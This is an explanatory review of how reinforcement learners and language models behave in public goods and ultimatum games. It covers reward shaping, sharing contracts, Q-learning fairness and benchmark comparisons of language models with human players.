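Zhang and colleagues tested three players with a multiplier of 2, so $m$ was two-thirds and the weight had to exceed 0.5. They started the weight at 0.85, and all three agents learned to contribute. In the four-player example with $m = 0.4$, the weight has to exceed 0.8, so starting at 0.85 would only just be enough.

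When one or two of the three players were selfish learners, the socially aware agents cooperated at first and then stopped. A contributor earns less than a free-rider in the same group, and therefore less than the average, so its weight falls until contributing no longer seems worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable because it prevents exploitation. But two contributors in their game still gain 0.67 each when the third player free-rides, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. So when the two cooperative agents stop contributing, all three players lose their profit.

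The rule also does little to create goodwill. If all the agents behave alike, each earns the average and the weights do not change. Three agents that start with a weight of 0.4 would all learn to free-ride. The cooperation in the experiment comes from the high starting weight that the designer chose.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler method. They added a bonus of 0.75 units to each agent's payoff for every contributor in the group centred on that agent, including the agent itself. The multiplier at which the whole grid switched from free-riding to contributing then fell from 5.0 to 4.4. They describe the bonus as a way to guide learning without altering the structure of the game. However, the bonus changes when contributing is the dominant choice. An agent on this grid belongs to five groups of five, and contributing one unit to each changes its payoff by $r - 5$, where $r$ is the multiplier.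 The bonus adds 0.75 to that, so contributing becomes dominant once $r$ is above 4.25. Nearly all of the improvement would therefore be expected from rewarding agents for contributing.

In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) defined an agent's utility as its return from the pot raised to a power $\beta$, plus the money it kept. They call agents with $\beta$ below 1 risk-averse and those with $\beta$ above 1 risk-seeking, since the return from the pot is the uncertain part. In their simulations, risk-averse agents contributed much less, whether or not they were uncertain about the multiplier. Risk-seeking agents contributed more when the multiplier was uncertain, even in games where free-riding earned an agent more money whatever the others did.

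The exponent can change the game even without uncertainty. Suppose two players have 4 coins each and the multiplier is 1.5. If one player contributes, the other gets 6 coins from the pot by contributing too, or gets 3 from the pot and keeps 4 by free-riding. If one player does not contribute, the other gets 3 coins from the pot by contributing or keeps 4 by free-riding.

| $\beta$ | Other contributes: contribute or free-ride | Other free-rides: contribute or free-ride | Best choice |
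|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 | Always free-ride |
| 1.2 | 8.6 or 7.7 | 3.7 or 4 | Do as the other does |
| 1.5 | 14.7 or 9.2 | 5.2 or 4 | Always contribute |

A modest change in $\beta$ turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, and a larger change removes the dilemma. The result also depends on the unit of money. If each player has 400 cents instead of 4 coins, always contributing is already best at $\beta = 1.2$. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra cooperation comes from an attitude to risk and how much from valuing money from the pot more highly.

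### Does a changed reward change the game?

An obvious objection to these methods is that changing the agents' rewards changes the game. If contributing is the best choice under the new reward, a learner that contributes has solved an easy problem and left the original dilemma unsolved. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* adds that studies often do not explain where the extra rewards come from, and that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt them. A company that rewards its trading agent for the average payoff would lose money to a competitor that does not.

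Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) reply in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* that the original payoffs in a simulation may misstate what people want. A designer who rewards each agent for its own points but wants the group to do well has chosen the wrong objective, and adding the group's payoff to each agent's reward corrects it. This is a good answer when one designer controls all the agents, but it does not help when the agents belong to different owners who each want their own agent to earn more.

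For that case, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* proposes a contract in which the agents agree, before the game, to pass fixed shares of their rewards to each other. The payments come out of points the agents earn, so the group's total is unchanged and no extra bonus is needed. The agents still maximise the points they end up with. The contract changes the game, but selfish players could agree to it, provided that someone can enforce it.

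Whichever method researchers use, they should report the results in the original payoffs, because a rise in the modified reward could come entirely from the bonus. Zhang and Zhao, for example, penalized their agents for crowding during training and then measured the population's payoff without the penalty.

### How much of its reward an agent can keep

The contract raises the question of how much the agents need to share. Suppose each keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ players. If an agent contributes one more point, its own reward before sharing changes by $m-1$, and each of the others receives $m$ more. After sharing, the contributor's reward changes by

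$$s\,(m-1) + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,(n-1)\,m \;=\; m - s.$$

The agent therefore does better by contributing when $s < m$ and is indifferent when $s = m$. The number of players cancels out, so group size affects this condition only if it changes $m$.

In the four-player example, each agent can keep just under 40% of its rewards and must give each of the others a little over 20%. The table shows what a player ends up with if the other three contribute all 20 points.

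| Share kept | If he contributes 20 | If he contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 44 |
| 50% | 32 | 34 |
| 40% | 32 | 32 |
| 30% | 32 | 30 |
| 25% | 32 | 29 |

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) call this limit on $s$ the self-interest level in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They define it as the largest share agents can keep while all of them still strictly prefer to cooperate. Because the preference must be strict, $s$ must stay below $m$. In their public goods example, the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier than the rest, so full contribution requires $s$ to be below the lower multiplier divided by $n$. With a single multiplier, that bound is $r/n$, or $m$, which agrees with the derivation. If the first 10 points in the four-player game earned a multiplier of 2.4 and the rest 1.6, agents that kept half of their rewards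 would contribute exactly 10 points.

The self-interest level cannot fall below $1/n$, because an agent that keeps $1/n$ of its reward is already maximising the group's total. So in the linear game the level ranges from $1/n$ to 1, as $m$ does in a social dilemma. In games with many time steps there is no formula for the level, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents with different values of $s$.

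An older measure gives a consistent answer. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), Apt and Schäfer ask what fraction of the group's total payoff one would have to add to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome for the group an equilibrium. For the linear game with $m$ below 1, they obtain

$$\frac{1-m}{r-1}.$$

In the four-player example this is 0.6 divided by 0.6, or 1. A player who adds the whole group's payoff to his own counts his own points twice and everyone else's once. With $s = 0.4$, he keeps 40% of his own points and receives 20% of each of the others', which is the same two-to-one ratio. Putting a weight of 0.8 on the group's average, as in the socially aware rule, also gives this ratio. Apt and Schäfer's measure only requires full contribution to be an equilibrium, while the self-interest level requires contributing to be best whatever the others do. The two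 agree here because the gain from contributing a point does not depend on what the other players do.

If a contract with $s$ just below $m$ binds only those who sign, a player can do better by staying out. The other three can still share among themselves, and contributing is still in their interest when $s$ is below $m$, so they end with 24 points each while the outsider gets 44. Each player would like to be the outsider, so the dilemma returns at the signing stage. A contract that takes effect only if all four sign avoids this, because a player who refuses gets 20 points instead of 32.

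The other weakness is that agents may take a long time to learn that contributing earns more than free-riding. At $s = 0.35$, contributing all 20 points earns an agent only 1 point more. If each of the other three contributes 0 or 20 points at random, the agent's reward varies with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The agent would then need to try each choice for about 80 rounds before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the agents share everything equally, so that $s$ is 0.25, the advantage is 3 points and about six rounds of each choice are enough.

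## Simulations of learning agents in the Ultimatum Game

Simulated learners in the Ultimatum Game have ended up at equal splits, at offers close to zero and at many divisions in between. The outcome depends partly on whether the agents' rewards include any concern for fairness, but also on which offers they can make, what they remember and whether they keep meeting the same partner.

### How an agent is set up

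An agent that plays both roles needs an offer to make as proposer and an acceptance threshold to use as responder. It usually chooses the threshold before seeing the offer. Researchers can fix the roles, alternate them or draw them at random, and they can let agents choose any number between 0 and 100 or limit them to a short list. The reward is usually the agent's own points, so a rejection gives both agents zero.

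A reward of zero shows that a choice was bad, but not which choice would be better. Suppose a proposer tries offers of 20 and 25 with a responder whose threshold is 40. Both offers earn nothing, so comparing them gives the proposer no reason to offer more. An agent that picks at random from a short list will eventually try 40, but one that adjusts a number in small steps can get stuck. De Jong and colleagues therefore added a rule to their learning automata, which work in small steps. When both trials earn zero, a proposer raises its offer and a responder lowers its threshold. This makes agreement more likely, but the agents no longer learn from reward alone.

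### Early work with continuous offers

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, used Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion as the reward. Only the proposer learned, while the responder followed a fixed rule of rejecting any offer that gave it negative utility. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.3, the lowest offer it would accept was 27.3 of the 100 points. The proposer started at an equal split and learned to offer 27.7 points on average. When the responder could not reject, the proposer kept all 100 points, but it offered half when $\beta$ was raised to 0.7.

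Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts these offers. The experiment shows that a learner can find a threshold someone else has set, but not that learning produces such thresholds.

In a three-player version, two learners each took a share of the 100 points and the third player got the rest. The three ended with 41, 41 and 18 points. The first player could have taken about 64 without causing a rejection. But both learners raised their claims together from an equal start, and by the time the third player was close to rejecting, neither could take more unless the other took less.

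In their network study, first published in 2008, de Jong and colleagues left fairness out of the reward. Each agent used one number as both its offer and its threshold, and played with its neighbours in a network where a few agents had many links. Some agents never learned and always offered and required 45 points, as examples of human behaviour. Half of the learners started near 45 and half near zero. In one version, responders could also rewire the network by replacing a neighbour who offered too little with one of that neighbour's neighbours.

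The table shows the results for populations of 50, with offers converted to points out of 100. The averages include the fixed agents.

| Fixed agents | Average offer, no rewiring | Offers accepted, no rewiring | Average offer, rewiring | Offers accepted, rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 63% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 30% | 29 | 59% | 45 | 81% |
| 50% | 41 | 70% | 45 | 89% |
| 80% | 45 | 87% | 45 | 96% |

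Rewiring helped because links became concentrated on the agents that offered 45, so the learners met a good example much more often. In a population of 100 with 10% fixed agents, one agent ended up with links to 70 others.

Without fixed agents, offers fell almost to zero. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of their learning rule, because two automata that adjust towards each other's numbers tend to drift downwards. But the rewards don't counter the drift either. With random roles, agents that all share a number average 50 points per game whatever that number is, so they benefit from agreeing but gain nothing extra by settling on 45 instead of 0.

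Two other additions had little effect. In one, agents chose partners using news of each proposer's offer, which spread through a second network. This made no significant difference, because even in a population of 50, only about a quarter of the news an agent received concerned one of its neighbours. In the other, agents could decline to play, and about half of the games never took place. Agents avoided partners whose offers differed from their own, so they could not learn from those partners. De Jong and colleagues' agents used reputation to choose partners, not to set offers, so neither result counts against the reputation model of Nowak and colleagues, in which proposers offer less to responders known to accept little.

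### Offers to a group

*Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) simulates a game in which one proposer makes an offer to several responders. If enough of them accept, the proposer keeps the rest of the sum and all the responders share the offer equally. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The 50 agents learn by the Roth–Erev rule, which makes a strategy more likely in proportion to what it has earned.

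Offers were higher when more responders had to accept them. For example, a proposer might face three responders who each accept an offer of 40 points with 70% probability and an offer of 60 with 90% probability.

| Acceptances needed | Group accepts 40 | Proposer's average from 40 | Group accepts 60 | Proposer's average from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 58 | 99.9% | 40 |
| 2 | 78% | 47 | 97% | 39 |
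| 3 | 34% | 21 | 73% | 29 |

The proposer earns more by offering 40 if one or two acceptances are enough, and by offering 60 if all three responders must accept. The same reasoning explains why the effect of group size depended on the rule. When a single acceptance was enough, proposers offered less to larger groups, because at least one responder was likely to accept, but they offered more to larger groups when all of them had to accept.

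Thresholds rose towards 50 in larger groups, but this is weak evidence that the responders had learned to insist on more. Santos and colleagues suggest that each responder's share of an offer is smaller in a large group, so the responder has less to gain by learning a low threshold. Responders who chose thresholds at random would also average near 50. Higher offers also don't necessarily divide the points equally. If a proposer offers 50 points to three responders, each gets fewer than 17, while an equal division among the four players would require an offer of 75.

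### Q-learning with three possible offers

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained equal splits from agents rewarded only for their own points. Two Q-learning agents played each other repeatedly and took turns as proposer. The proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 points, and the responder chose its threshold from the same three values. Each agent kept a separate table of estimates for each role. The state was one of the nine possible combinations of the previous round's offer and threshold. Agents chose at random 1% of the time, and the researchers measured their behaviour after 100 million rounds.

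Both agents mostly chose 50 when the learning rate was low (for example, 0.1) and the discount factor was high (for example, 0.9). With a discount factor of 0.1, the same agents settled on an offer and a threshold of 30. With a learning rate of 0.9, each new reward nearly erased what the agents had learned, and their behaviour was unstable even when the discount factor was high.

Zheng and colleagues explain the equal splits in two stages. In the first, which lasts about 60,000 rounds at these settings, agents drop the choices that lead to rejections or earn little. Suppose the thresholds are still random. An offer of 50 then earns the proposer an average of 33 points, compared with 23 for an offer of 30 and 20 for an offer of 80. The responder gives up the threshold of 80 because most offers fall below it. Three combinations remain:

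- an offer of 50 with a threshold of 50
- an offer of 30 with a threshold of 30
- an offer of 50 with a threshold of 30

In the second stage, the last of these disappears when the proposer learns that the responder will accept 30 and cuts its offer. The responder sometimes tries a threshold of 50 and gets nothing that round. If the proposer reacts by offering 50, both agents then earn 50 points in every round and the equal split becomes stable. Otherwise, the responder returns to 30 and the low offer becomes stable.

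Once the estimates have formed, random trials rarely change them, so a pair tends to stay with one outcome. An average over many runs therefore mostly reflects how many pairs reached each outcome.

### Does fairness emerge without outside help?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising one's own accumulated reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation or population structure. Their agents are not rewarded for fairness itself, but in this set-up the responder has a selfish reason to refuse low offers because it will face the same proposer again.

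Suppose the proposer offers 30, and will switch to 50 for good after one refusal. A responder that accepts gets 30 points in every round. One that refuses gets nothing now and 50 in every later round. If the roles are fixed and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, refusing is worthwhile when

$$\frac{50\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{30}{1-\gamma},$$

or when $\gamma$ is at least 0.6. At 0.9, it still pays if the proposer gives in only after four refusals. This is the repeated game again, as in the simulations where Q-learners contribute to a public good because others will respond. The subgame-perfect prediction for a single game does not apply to these agents.

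The formula also explains why equal splits became less common as the low offer rose. If the low offer is $l$ instead of 30, the discount factor has to be at least $l/50$. Zheng and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.9 and varied the low offer. Nearly all choices were equal splits when the low offer was 10, and about 80% were when it was 25. At 45, where the minimum discount factor is exactly 0.9, the agents chose the low and the equal option about equally often.

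Repetition leads to equal splits only if the proposer can notice a refusal and respond to it. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, changed the proposer's state so that it contained only its own last offer. With rewards based on points alone, equal splits disappeared and both agents settled on 30. The proposer could not tell whether the responder had accepted or refused its last offer, so it could not learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal.

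In the original set-up, the proposer sees the responder's threshold even after an accepted offer, whereas proposers in most experiments with people learn only whether the responder accepted. This gives the Q-learners something close to the reputation in Nowak and colleagues' model, since each proposer knows what its partner was recently willing to accept. Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 agents in a row, each playing with its two neighbours, and again found equal choices more than 80% of the time. But every agent kept separate tables for each neighbour, so these were still repeated games between known partners and do not show what would happen among strangers.

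Taking turns as proposer matters much less. Zheng and colleagues got very similar results with alternating, random and fixed roles, because the agents keep separate estimates for their two roles. An agent that alternates averages 50 points per round whether the two agents agree on offers of 30 or 50, so it has little to gain from equal offers. But it doesn't take this into account, because it never sets its gain as a responder against its loss as a proposer.

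It is harder to judge how much the result depends on the list of offers. The equal split was always the middle of three options, and it started with an advantage because it was the proposer's best reply to random thresholds. If the list were 30, 60 and 80, an offer of 60 would have that advantage, earning the proposer an average of 27 points, compared with 23 for offering 30 and 20 for offering 80. A responder would also gain more by holding out for 60 than for 50. The agents might then settle on 60, which would suggest that they had learned to hold out for the middle option rather than for equality. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a list of three offers is a simplification, but they did not test one without an equal split.

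Models with more closely spaced options have produced lower offers. Offers settled at 22.5 points in Gale and colleagues' model, where proposers had 40 options, and fell almost to zero in de Jong and colleagues' model when there were no fixed examples. Neither kind of agent remembered its last round with each partner, so these studies do not isolate the effect of a list of three fixed options. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a study on a grid in which agents use Q-learning to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold. These agents reached fairer outcomes than imitators did, which suggests that fairness can increase somewhat without such a list.

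### Adding a reward for equality

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when agents also value equality. Each agent keeps two tables of estimates, one for its points and one for a fairness reward, which it receives whenever both players' payoffs are equal. It chooses by a weighted sum of the two estimates, with weight $\omega$ on fairness and $1-\omega$ on points. The roles are fixed, and the possible offers are again 30, 50 and 80.

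With no weight on fairness, both agents chose 50 about 85% of the time. As the weight rose, the percentage of the proposer's offers that were equal approached 100%. The responder's threshold changed less steadily. With a fairness reward of 20 points, the responder mostly chose a threshold of 50 at a weight of 0.2, 30 at 0.5, and 50 again at 0.8.

The first change happens because the proposer no longer needs the threat of a refusal to offer an equal share. At low weights, it cuts its offer to 30 when the responder's threshold is 30. Above a weight of about 0.3, it tends to offer 50 even then. The responder can therefore lower its threshold without losing its equal share, and it gains 30 points on the rare occasions when the proposer offers 30 at random.

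The return to a high threshold depends on how the researchers define fairness. If the responder rejects an offer of 30, both players get zero, which counts as equal. Rejecting therefore earns the fairness reward of 20, and accepting earns 30 points. On these immediate rewards, accepting is better when

$$30\,(1-\omega) > 20\,\omega,$$

or when the weight is below 0.6. This fits the low threshold at 0.5 and the high one at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues compare the low threshold at moderate weights to forgiveness in everyday life. In the simulation, it is a response to a proposer that makes low offers only by accident, so it is a poor model of how people respond to someone who is being deliberately unfair.

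They also tested a proposer that was rewarded only for points and saw only its own last offer, paired with a responder that valued fairness. Both agents settled on 30 when the fairness reward and its weight were low, and on 50 when they were high enough. Repeated play made refusing worthwhile for the selfish agents, but this responder's preference for fairness makes it worthwhile even if refusing has no effect on later offers, much as inequity aversion does in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

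### A few artificial players among imitators

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, asked whether a minority of artificial players could make a population fairer. The "human" players are also simulated, and they tend to copy others who earn more. Without outside influence, their offers and thresholds fall to zero. The artificial players do not learn. They are more likely to accept higher offers, and they try to offer each "human" player exactly its threshold, so a player with a higher threshold earns more from them.

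When artificial players account for 10% of a human-like player's games, the population can end in three ways:

- **Success:** offers and thresholds rise to a common level above zero.
- **Failure:** both fall to zero, as they would without artificial players.
- **Unintended consequences:** human-like players have high thresholds but make lower offers, so they reject each other and reach agreements only with artificial players.

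The starting offers and thresholds determine which of these happens. Success also requires the artificial players to distinguish sharply between good and bad offers. A human-like player that raises its offer by a point loses that point in 90% of its games and can gain only in the other 10%. In the main example, the artificial players accept half of all offers of 25. Cimpeanu and Stewart's formula then implies that success is possible only if they accept roughly 92% of offers of 30 and 8% of offers of 20.

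Even success in this example is modest, because the formula puts the final offer at only about 25 to 27 points. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that the unintended outcome disappears if the artificial players set the level at 50 instead of 25, and success then means equal splits.

The analysis behind the unintended outcome assumes that strategies change in small steps. Suppose human-like players offer about 30 and require 50. A player that lowers its threshold to 49 gains nothing from the other human-like players, because their offers are still too low, and it gets slightly less from the artificial players. But a player that lowered its threshold to 30 at once would start accepting offers from everyone. The outcome may therefore be less stable in a population that tries larger changes.

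Cimpeanu and Stewart also let the artificial players reveal that they are artificial. This can benefit them if it helps them judge thresholds more accurately and does not change the human-like players' behaviour too much. These are assumptions about how people would react, and no real people took part.

### Equality, agreement and human-like offers

These studies measure success by whether the players end with equal payoffs, how often they agree, and whether their offers and rejections resemble those of people. These measures can give conflicting results.

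An outcome can be equal and still leave both players with nothing. When Zhang and colleagues' agents cared only about fairness, the proposer always offered 50 and the responder chose each of its three thresholds about equally often. A responder with a threshold of 80 rejects an offer of 50, so about a third of the games gave both players nothing, yet still counted as fair. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's unintended outcome, 90% of a human-like player's games end in rejection, while a population of completely selfish players agrees every time.

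Whether payoffs are equal also depends on the period over which researchers measure them. If two agents alternate roles and always offer 30, their payoffs are unequal in every round but equal over any even number of rounds.

Agreement rates can mislead too. De Jong and colleagues found that responders accepted only 63% of offers in populations where all offers had fallen almost to zero, although these agents had nearly converged. The researchers lowered each threshold by 1% before counting agreements, to allow for small differences. This allowance is almost half a point for a threshold of 45 points but practically nothing for a threshold near zero, so tiny differences between agents probably counted as disagreements.

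The share of equal offers can fall while the average offer rises. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, when the low option rose from 25 to 45 points, the share of equal offers fell from about 80% to about 50%, but the average offer rose from about 45 to about 47.5 points. Both averages would be well within the range of offers people make.

Matching people's average offer is therefore an easy test, especially when the researcher supplies 50 as an option. Matching their rejections is harder. Zheng and colleagues note that their responders would refuse an offer below 20 about 80% of the time, much as people often do. But by the end of the first stage, their agents agree in nearly every round, whereas people reject about 16% of offers. People also make generous offers in their first game, while some pairs of Q-learners were still switching between offers of 30 and 50 after 90,000 rounds.

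## Language models as players

A large language model can play either game without having practised it. The experimenter gives the model a text, called a prompt, that explains the rules and asks for a contribution or an offer, then takes the number from the model's reply. In a repeated game, the prompt for each round also lists what happened in earlier rounds.

### Three ways a language model can learn

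The simulated agents in the last two sections mostly started with no knowledge of the game and changed their behaviour after each reward. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, and playing the game usually doesn't change its weights. Its behaviour can come from training before the game, adaptation during the game, or further training on the game's rewards.

Before the game, developers train the model to predict vast amounts of text, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The text probably includes many papers on public goods and ultimatum experiments, so a model may have learned how people usually play before its first move. During the game, the history in the prompt can change the model's next answer, but its parameters, the numbers set in training, stay the same. If the experimenter clears the history, earlier rounds no longer affect the model's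 answers. Further training on the game's rewards would change the parameters, much as a Q-learning agent updates its table.

All the experiments below keep the language models' parameters fixed. The models can react to the payoffs listed in a prompt, but a high payoff does not automatically make a choice more likely the way it does for a Q-learner.

### First and last rounds

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve fairly small models that anyone can download and run. Four copies of one model played the running example for ten rounds, with 20 points each and $m = 0.4$. The models also played the Ultimatum Game with 100 points. In this set of tests, called SILICA, a model had to come within 2 points of the human average for contributions and within 5 for offers. Bin Tareaf fixed these limits in advance.

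| Model | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.4 | 15.8 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.6 | 60 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.0 | 17.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.0 | 19.8 | 22 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.6 | 15.8 | 49 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 15.6 | 51 |
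| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 19.4 | 47 |
| R1-Distill-7B | – | – | 20 |

In the Public Goods Game, eight of the eleven models with enough data matched the human first-round average of 10 points. None of the eleven matched the human last-round average, which Bin Tareaf put at 3 points. The 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West collected imply a tenth-round average of about 5.4 points, and no model came within 2 points of that either. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and three contributed the same amount. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, and it had started at 3 points. In the Ultimatum Game, only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average offer of 40.

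The first-round matches are weaker evidence than they look. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B averaged 10 points in every run. That is half the endowment, an obvious answer for a program with no particular reason to pick another number. People have a similar average, but some contribute nothing and others contribute a lot. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a single first-round contribution 100 times each. DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly half every time, which was more than the people in their comparison data contributed, while Qwen2.5-7B contributed less than those people.

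Simple programs reproduced the decline better than most of the language models did. Bin Tareaf ran conditional cooperators through the same ten rounds, and their contributions fell from 9.6 points to 1.4. Contributions from learners using the Roth–Erev rule fell by only 0.6 points, as expected, because these learners need many rounds to learn to free-ride.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same lack of decline in a more controlled comparison. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and combined them with different wordings and other settings to make 360 versions of the game. In the human experiment used for comparison, people reduced their contributions by 0.91 points per round. The models' average contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 points per round. Contributions fell in only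 a few versions, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with a prompt that told it to compete.

### Four copies of the same player

Flat contributions might mean that a model ignores the other players, but researchers cannot establish this from a group of identical copies. Suppose each player contributes 5 points plus half of what the others contributed on average in the last round. Four such players who start at 10 points will stay at 10, although each is responding to the others. The same player would drop to 5 if its three partners contributed nothing. A group of copies also lacks the mixture of free-riders and imperfect matchers that may help explain the decline in human contributions.

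Teo told models what the other three players would contribute and asked for their response, much as Fischbacher and colleagues did with students in Zurich. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 0.47 and 0.70 points more for each extra point from the others, depending on how much randomness he allowed in its answers. This is close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly responded. So the largest model behaves like a conditional cooperator when asked, even though its contributions do not decline when it plays with copies of itself.

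The end of the game provides clearer evidence. Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model either that the game would last ten rounds or that it would continue after each round with a probability of 80%. The model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 points more in the second case. A selfish player could also have good reason to do this, since full contribution can be an equilibrium in the running example when the probability of continuing is at least 50%. But when the prompt said that the current round was the last, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. A selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round, and people typically contribute somewhat less than in earlier rounds. Teo notes that larger commercial models in a benchmark by Affonso (2026) did defect in the last round, so this failure may be specific to smaller models.

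Teo explains these results with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In his account, a model retrieves a fixed level for a familiar type of game and keeps to it. This describes guessing games reasonably well, since each further step of reasoning changes the best answer, but it fits the linear Public Goods Game poorly. Free-riding is the dominant strategy there, so a selfish player at level 1 or above would contribute nothing, and the number of reasoning steps cannot explain a model's contributions.

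### Partners that follow fixed rules

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with copies by also having models play with scripted partners. They used newer commercial models and a different public goods problem, the collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining units with probability $p$.

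An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to end with $40(1-p)$ units, so the group does better by contributing nothing when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, a player who keeps everything expects 36 units. At $p = 0$, contributing is a waste, whatever the player thinks about risk or the others' welfare.

The table shows the average contribution per player in groups of six copies. The last three columns come from a neutrally worded prompt that also stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

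| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. That prompt said the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split, but neutral wording alone made little difference, and removing the hint did not reduce any model's contribution. Stating the goal greatly reduced contributions at zero risk, so part of the apparent generosity came from not telling the models what to aim for. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at low risk than at high risk. A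 player who strongly dislikes risk might contribute 20 units even at $p = 0.1$, so the flat contributions at positive risk are weaker evidence than the contributions at zero risk.

When Huynh and colleagues asked separately whether contributing or keeping everything paid more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. A model that can work out the best choice when asked may still not choose it in the game.

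Four of the models did respond to their scripted partners, so "without adaptation" is too strong. For each of them, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained almost none. However, they did not respond in the way that would have earned them the most. They played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

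Some contributions could not be justified by any belief about the partners. When all five partners always contributed 4 units, the pool reached its target without the model's help. Grok 4.20 still contributed an average of 16.2 units after the outcome was settled, and Qwen3-235B contributed 8.1. The other three models contributed about 1 unit or less. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this waste may come from addition errors.

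Mixing models also revealed weaknesses that did not appear among copies of a single model. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the 120-unit target by contributing exactly 2 units each per round, which left no margin for a missed contribution. Qwen3-235B usually contributes the same amount for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When it took one of the six seats, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

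### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a more complicated Public Goods Game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined one of two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the target 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

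The table shows averages over all 15 rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a player as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
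| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The four models that contributed the most were all ordinary models rather than reasoning models. The strongest case of free-riding is o1-mini, whose contributions eventually collapsed to zero. Its written explanations often referred to maximising its own payoff or to the Nash equilibrium. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are less certain because each comes from a single run.

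The three versions of o3-mini fit the title less well. At low and medium reasoning effort, the model contributed about half of its tokens and rarely free-rode. Its average contribution rose with effort, although it also free-rode most often at high effort. The ordinary and reasoning models differ in much besides reasoning, including training data and size, so the comparison shows that some reasoning models free-ride but not that reasoning caused it.

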